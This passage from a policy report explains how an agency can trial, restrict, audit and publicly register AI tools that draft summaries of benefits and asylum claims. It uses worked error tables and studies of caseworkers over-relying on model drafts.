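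In either design, no caseworker should see both versions of a pair, because the second would reveal what the first was testing for. Magesh and colleagues also left out claims that any of their eight adjudicators had originally worked on. The agency should mix the unusual files among many usual ones, because adjudicators who see an unusual case every few minutes will start looking for the next. If one file in five is unusual, a caseworker has to decide 100 files to cover 20 unusual ones, which takes ten weeks at the Colorado pace of ten claims a week. The order should also be random. Caseworkers in Los Angeles spent less time on each question as the test went on, so unusual files placed at the end would get less attention.

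Aided caseworkers should see the tool's real output, which the agency can save in advance so that everyone gets the same draft. Gosciak and colleagues instead planted wrong suggestions, mostly adding them to one easy, one medium and one hard question at a time. That was a good way to study how people respond to bad advice, but it would not reproduce the effect of a tool whose mistakes are concentrated on people like Ms R.

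The agency must also decide when caseworkers see the draft. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered exam questions, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. Overall accuracy rose from 46 to 58 percent. This design records good and bad changes separately for each person. The rate of bad changes depends heavily on the denominator. Averaged across the models, participants went from right to wrong in 2.8 percent of all trials. Among participants who had started with the right answer, 10.3 percent switched to a wrong one when the model's answer was wrong, and 5.6 percent did so even when it was right.

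One participant correctly gave weight to a patient's report of good hearing, then changed the answer after the analysis emphasized that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. A draft could affect an adjudicator similarly if it recommended paying Ms R but emphasized her dislike of the new shifts. The trial should therefore score the adjudicator's final decision, regardless of the draft's quality.

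Answering first probably protects people somewhat, so this design may understate the harm in an office where the draft appears as soon as someone opens the file. An agency with enough staff could compare three groups: one without the tool, one that sees the draft first, and one that must read the file and record a provisional outcome before the draft appears. The third group would show whether changing the order of work is enough to protect unusual claimants.

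Even a well-run trial lasts only a few weeks, and its participants know they are being studied, so Magesh and colleagues recommend further evaluation during real use. Adjudicators who have seen a hundred good drafts might check the next one less carefully.

For a tool that suggests questions, the agency would instead count how often adjudicators with and without the tool learned from the official playing Ms R about the missing guard.

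## Deciding which cases the tool may touch and auditing its use

In the trial example, the drafting aid cut mistakes in 10,000 claims from 860 to 520 but raised the number of unusual claimants who got the wrong outcome from 100 to 140. An agency with these results could adopt the tool, restrict it to some claims or stop using it.

### Adopt, restrict or stop

The agency can reasonably adopt the tool for every claim if the trial rules out errors on unusual claims rising by more than the limit the agency set beforehand. A rise from 20 to 28 percent would exceed most limits. The agency owes each claimant an individual assessment and could not answer Ms R's appeal by saying that 340 fewer people get the wrong outcome overall, though an official might still favour adoption for that reason.

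Restricting the tool works if staff can recognise the risky claims before it runs. Suppose screening keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 claims away from the tool, including 300 of the 500 unusual ones.

| Policy | Wrong on unusual claims | Wrong on usual claims | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 760 | 860 |
| Tool for every claim | 140 | 380 | 520 |
| Tool for all but the 1,000 | 116 | 408 | 524 |

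The restriction preserves almost all of the overall gain and removes 24 of the 40 extra mistakes. Unusual claimants are still worse off than with no tool, because the screening misses 200 of them. The screening could also add a risk, since an adjudicator may assume that a claim that passed it is ordinary.

The agency should stop using the tool if the extra mistakes occur in claims that nobody can recognise in advance, and neither a better tool nor different working rules prevent those mistakes. It should also stop if it can't spare specialists to audit the tool, because it then couldn't tell when the results got worse.

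### Time saved and time lost

Delay harms claimants, and unusual claimants probably suffer more of it than most. In Britain, asylum decisions have no enforceable time limit, and waits of more than six months are common in cases the Home Office calls "non-straightforward", according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. Most legal challenges to such delays fail. A tool that shortened the queue would help these applicants too.

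A wrong refusal also causes delay. The Electronic Immigration Network noted that asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, when the Home Office reported saving 23 minutes per transcript. Suppose a tool shortens the wait by two weeks for each of 10,000 claimants but leads to 40 more wrong refusals among the 500 who are unusual. The 500 save 1,000 weeks in total, but the 40 spend about 2,000 weeks waiting for their appeals, even if all of them appeal and win. The other 9,500 claimants save 19,000 weeks, so the unusual claimants' loss would not be visible in a single total.

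Saving minutes on a task may not shorten the queue. The Electronic Immigration Network reports an Open Rights Group analysis of the months since April 2026, when the summary tool went into full use. Initial asylum decisions were running about 42 percent below the same period in 2025, and the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. Staffing or the mix of claims could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions, but they also don't support the idea that applicants now wait less.

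Managers can also use up the time saved by raising targets. In Tuckett's survey, 84 percent of asylum decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2 percent said quality. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, although none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target.

An agency could instead spend the time saved on the claims it keeps away from the tool. Saving 23 minutes on each of 9,000 claims frees 3,450 hours, or almost three and a half hours for each of the other 1,000. If that extra time cut the error rate on the 300 unusual claims in that smaller group from 20 to 14 percent, the total number of unusual claimants with the wrong outcome would fall from 116 to 98, slightly fewer than with no tool.

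### Working rules for caseworkers

Agencies can also change how caseworkers use the tool. The evidence for the following rules comes mostly from people who do not decide claims.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keep some claim types away from the tool | Agencies already ban some tools from some work, but no trial has measured the effect on claimants |
| Record a view before seeing the draft | Tests with doctors and shoppers |
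| Link each statement to its source | Tests with doctors and law students |
| List facts that cut against the draft | Tests with volunteers |
| Let the claimant see and correct the summary | Proposed only |

### Keeping some claims away

The paired tests show which exceptions a tool handles badly, and the agency can keep claims that might raise them away from the tool. For example, it could add a question about safety to its application form and have people decide every resignation case where the claimant answers yes. This protects those claimants even if the adjudicator would have trusted a bad draft. It doesn't protect someone who, like Ms R, might not think the question applies to her.

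Staff may not follow a written ban. The Home Office does not permit Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but some staff used it anyway. Inspectors found that officials had handled 11 of 102 sampled adult cases through a streamlined process, although the department had told the inspectors it used no such process. The department later said staff had stopped using it for adults by August 2025, which was after the sampled decisions. Tuckett found that one unit had used the process regularly and another had not used it at all.

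Excluding claims from the tool is more reliable if the software refuses to produce a draft for them. The caseworker also needs a way to withdraw a claim from the tool when a rare fact emerges late. Someone who has not read the draft should then decide the claim.

### Recording a view first

An adjudicator who must write down a provisional outcome before seeing the draft has to open the file before the draft can influence her. *Show me the evidence* groups this kind of rule, often called cognitive forcing, with remedies that make people consider the evidence for themselves, rather than with explanations of how reliable the system is. The Los Angeles caseworkers could barely tell good suggestions from bad, which is a reason to prefer rules that don't depend on judging the tool.

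In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans an AI summary and customer reviews for each of four products, in random order. Whichever source people read first anchored their judgment. The summary had less influence when it came second, while the reviews had about as much influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them, so an agency shouldn't rely on asking adjudicators whether a draft swayed them.

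The tool can still help if caseworkers see its answer after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

A confident first view can also make a mistake harder to correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from a model's. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58), after allowing for which answer was right. An adjudicator who skimmed Ms R's interview and confidently recorded "refuse" might reject a draft that cited what she had missed on page 31. The agency should therefore ask the adjudicator to record every reason Ms R gave for leaving, with page numbers, as well as the outcome.

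### Linking statements to sources

The best test of source links comes from debt cases that the Los Angeles Superior Court decides without a defence from the debtor. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the court's judges and lawyers on a tool that checks each case against seven legal requirements (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The software retrieves relevant pages, and a model picks out quotations and tables. The software then confirms that these appear in the file before the model writes a recommendation that cites them.

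The researchers trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 cases, with or without the tool. The files averaged 55 pages. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26 percent less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. The rarest defect in the test, a gap in the evidence of who owned the debt, arose in six of the 204 reviews in each group. Students found half of these defects whether or not they had the tool. Six cases per group are far too few to draw a conclusion, but an agency should ask for the detection rate on rare defects before assuming that links will help unusual claimants.

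Links can also make a wrong draft more convincing, as the study of physicians suggested, and they can't point to a fact the draft leaves out. The Los Angeles tool partly avoids the second problem by searching the file for each requirement. A similar tool for Ms R's agency would have to check every resignation for danger at work, and it could still miss the danger in her case because she described it in everyday words.

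Highlighting may be a simpler alternative. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time 206 law students took by 30 percent, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This supports the barristers' suggestion that the Home Office could use an index to direct officials to the relevant paragraphs.

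### Listing the facts against the draft

A list of opposing facts would show the missing guard beside the proposed refusal. But more text from a model may make little difference. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from an AI model. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

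In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model argued against the prevailing view in group discussions. One junior participant felt less alone in disagreeing, but another doubted that the extra effort was worth it if the outcome stayed the same. The simulated defence lawyer in the criminal cases replaced many wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals, which is a further risk.

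The list should therefore cover facts on both sides, and the tool should compile it from the original file before drafting an outcome, because a model that works only from its own draft will not recover a fact the draft left out. The agency can keep the work manageable by limiting the list to about five items and requiring the adjudicator to answer each in a sentence.

### Letting the claimant correct the summary

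Ms R is the person most likely to notice that a summary leaves out the guard. Asylum applicants in Britain can already correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they cannot see the summary made from it. Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to be fully open about the tools.

Many claimants would not reply. Worledge and colleagues report that only 6 percent of defendants respond in the Los Angeles debt cases. Some benefits and asylum claimants are ill, have no adviser or can't read the language of the summary. An agency should not treat silence as agreement, and should offer a phone call or an interpreter. It could limit the added delay by sending summaries only to people whose claims it proposes to refuse.

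The agency could easily test this rule with real officials by sending the summary to a random half of those people, then counting the decisive facts they add and the outcomes that change. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. The tool was a risk algorithm, not a language model, but the researchers measured what happened to the children and found fewer maltreatment-related hospital visits. An agency that tests working rules should likewise follow claimants to their final outcomes.

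### A monthly audit

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases in a month, flags 500 as unusual and can carry out 200 checks. Those checks would cover 2 percent of its decisions. The Home Office has cut its target for routine checks on asylum decisions to the same level, from 3.5 percent.

| | Flagged as unusual | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the month | 500 | 9,500 |
| Checks if the agency draws all 200 at random | About 10 | About 190 |
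| Checks if it splits them equally | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions found in the equal split | 20 | 2 |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the month | 100 | 190 |

The 22 wrong decisions are 11 percent of the checks. Reweighting by caseload, as with the test set, gives the overall error rate:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

Flagged claimants make up 5 percent of the caseload but about a third of the estimated mistakes. If the agency had drawn all 200 checks at random, only about ten would have been flagged cases, and it would have had roughly a one in nine chance of finding no mistakes among those ten (0.8¹⁰).

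For each check, a specialist should decide the claim from the original file before seeing the draft or the caseworker's decision. The specialist then compares that answer with the summary, the draft and the final outcome. The agency's logs help show where a mistake began. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office logs all questions put to its tools and can audit them. But a log of questions doesn't record whether an official opened page 31, so the agency needs to record that too.

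A high error rate alone does not prove that the tool is to blame, so the agency could have caseworkers decide a random 100 of the flagged claims without it and check those decisions too. If 12 of these were wrong, compared with 20 of the 100 aided decisions, the difference could still be chance. If the same rates held for three months, 36 of 300 unaided decisions and 60 of 300 aided ones would be wrong, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. The agency should decide before launch what result would make it pause the tool.

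### Flags, appeals and staff reports

The tool must not be the only source of flags. If it treats Ms R's claim as an ordinary resignation, it may draft a refusal and fail to flag the claim, which would then not get the closer checks. Flags should also be able to come from application forms, caseworkers, claimants' advisers and word searches of the original transcripts.

The 100 checks on other cases help measure what the flags miss. If three of those cases turn out to be unusual, auditors should look for what the three have in common and add a flag for it.

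Appeals expose some mistakes. Of the asylum refusals that a Home Office review unit withdrew before a hearing in 2024, 74 percent were wrong or partly flawed, according to Tuckett. But the unit reviewed only a limited number of appeals, and these figures omit people who do not appeal and people the agency wrongly paid. Because waits average nearly a year, appeals would also be slow to reveal a fault in a new tool. Even after a hearing, the result may not reach the people who made the mistake. A change of computer system had left the Home Office unable to send appeal outcomes to its decision-making units, a problem it expected to fix by the end of 2025.

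Staff reports undercount too, because caseworkers can't report omissions they haven't noticed, and the Home Office's inbox received only a handful.

People outside the team that runs the tool should repeat some of the checks. Illingworth reports that the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Officials are using these tools on real claims, and an audit of a changing tool can go out of date quickly, so repeated audits would be better than none.

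### Testing again after a change

A supplier can change the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name or screens. The agency can also change the results by rewriting the standing instructions or adding documents to the search database. In the tests on citizenship and spacecraft rules, one model's score fell and another's rose within about a month.

Canada requires departments to update a system's published impact assessment on a schedule and whenever its "functionality or scope" changes, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive*. An official could argue that a new model changes neither if it still writes summaries. A contract should therefore name model updates, require notice of them and let the agency keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

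The agency can run the new version on the paired files within days. If errors on unusual claims rise, it should keep the old version. If the new drafts differ noticeably from the old ones in length, tone or layout, it should also repeat the trial with caseworkers, because they may check a more fluent draft less carefully even if it is no less accurate.

### Public registers and notice

Britain's public register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which government departments must use to describe their algorithmic tools. By May 2025 it had gained 26 new records from central government and its agencies and ten from devolved and local government, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Neither asylum tool was on it in October 2026. The Home Office said that development began before the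 standard became mandatory and that it was completing the records retrospectively. But Illingworth notes that three other public bodies, including the courts service, have registered tools that write summaries, so tools of this kind can go on the register.

Canada requires more before launch. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* require departments to publish the impact assessment and the peer review findings, in full or in summary. Departments must also tell people in advance that a system will make all or part of a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partly automated decisions, including those on benefits and entry to the country. But the immigration department treats summarising as separate from decision-making, which could leave a summary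 tool outside these rules. A later review, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming that the department complies. That would at least make a named person answerable for the classification.

Agencies give several reasons for withholding information. The Home Office refused five of ten freedom of information requests about the asylum tools because answering would cost too much. Norris describes its silence towards claimants as a general practice that predates the tools. The Open Rights Group's *New report*, an October 2026 press release about AI across the immigration system, says officials routinely cite national security.

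Security can justify hiding the signs that trigger a fraud or border check, since people could learn to avoid them, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding how often a summary omits a decisive fact. Cost is a fair objection to searching thousands of old files for one request, but an agency that audits its tool every month would already have the main figures. Norris said in April that the department intended to publish updated equality assessments once both tools were in operation, but it had still not published them in October.

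A useful register entry would list the model, the claim types the tool may not touch and the latest error rates for usual and unusual claims. Ms R also needs a notice about her own claim. It could read: "We used software to summarise your interview. The summary is attached. Please tell us by 14 July if it leaves out any reason you gave for leaving your job."

### Reopening decisions

If an audit finds 20 wrong decisions in 100 flagged cases, the agency can expect about 80 more among the 400 flagged cases that nobody checked. Correcting only the 20 would leave the other claimants with wrong decisions just because their cases were not sampled. If the agency reviewed all 400, it would find about one mistake in every five files. Among the other 9,400 unchecked cases, it would have to read about 50 files to find one, so it should begin on those cases by searching for the faults the audit identified.

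For each mistake, the agency needs to know which version of the tool it used and which other claims went through that version. A caseworker who did not make the original decision should read the source documents for these claims without the tool, starting with people who face eviction or removal from the country. Where the law allows, the agency should suspend enforcement and extend appeal deadlines while it reviews their claims. If it finds that it paid someone by mistake, it can consider waiving recovery, since the claimant had no control over the draft.

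The Open Rights Group has called on the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools and help the applicants they have affected. The department does not tell applicants about the tools, so they can't be expected to ask for a review, and the agency has to begin it and write to them. In Ms R's case, the letter would say that the first decision overlooked her statement about the guard, and the agency would pay her from the date of her original claim.
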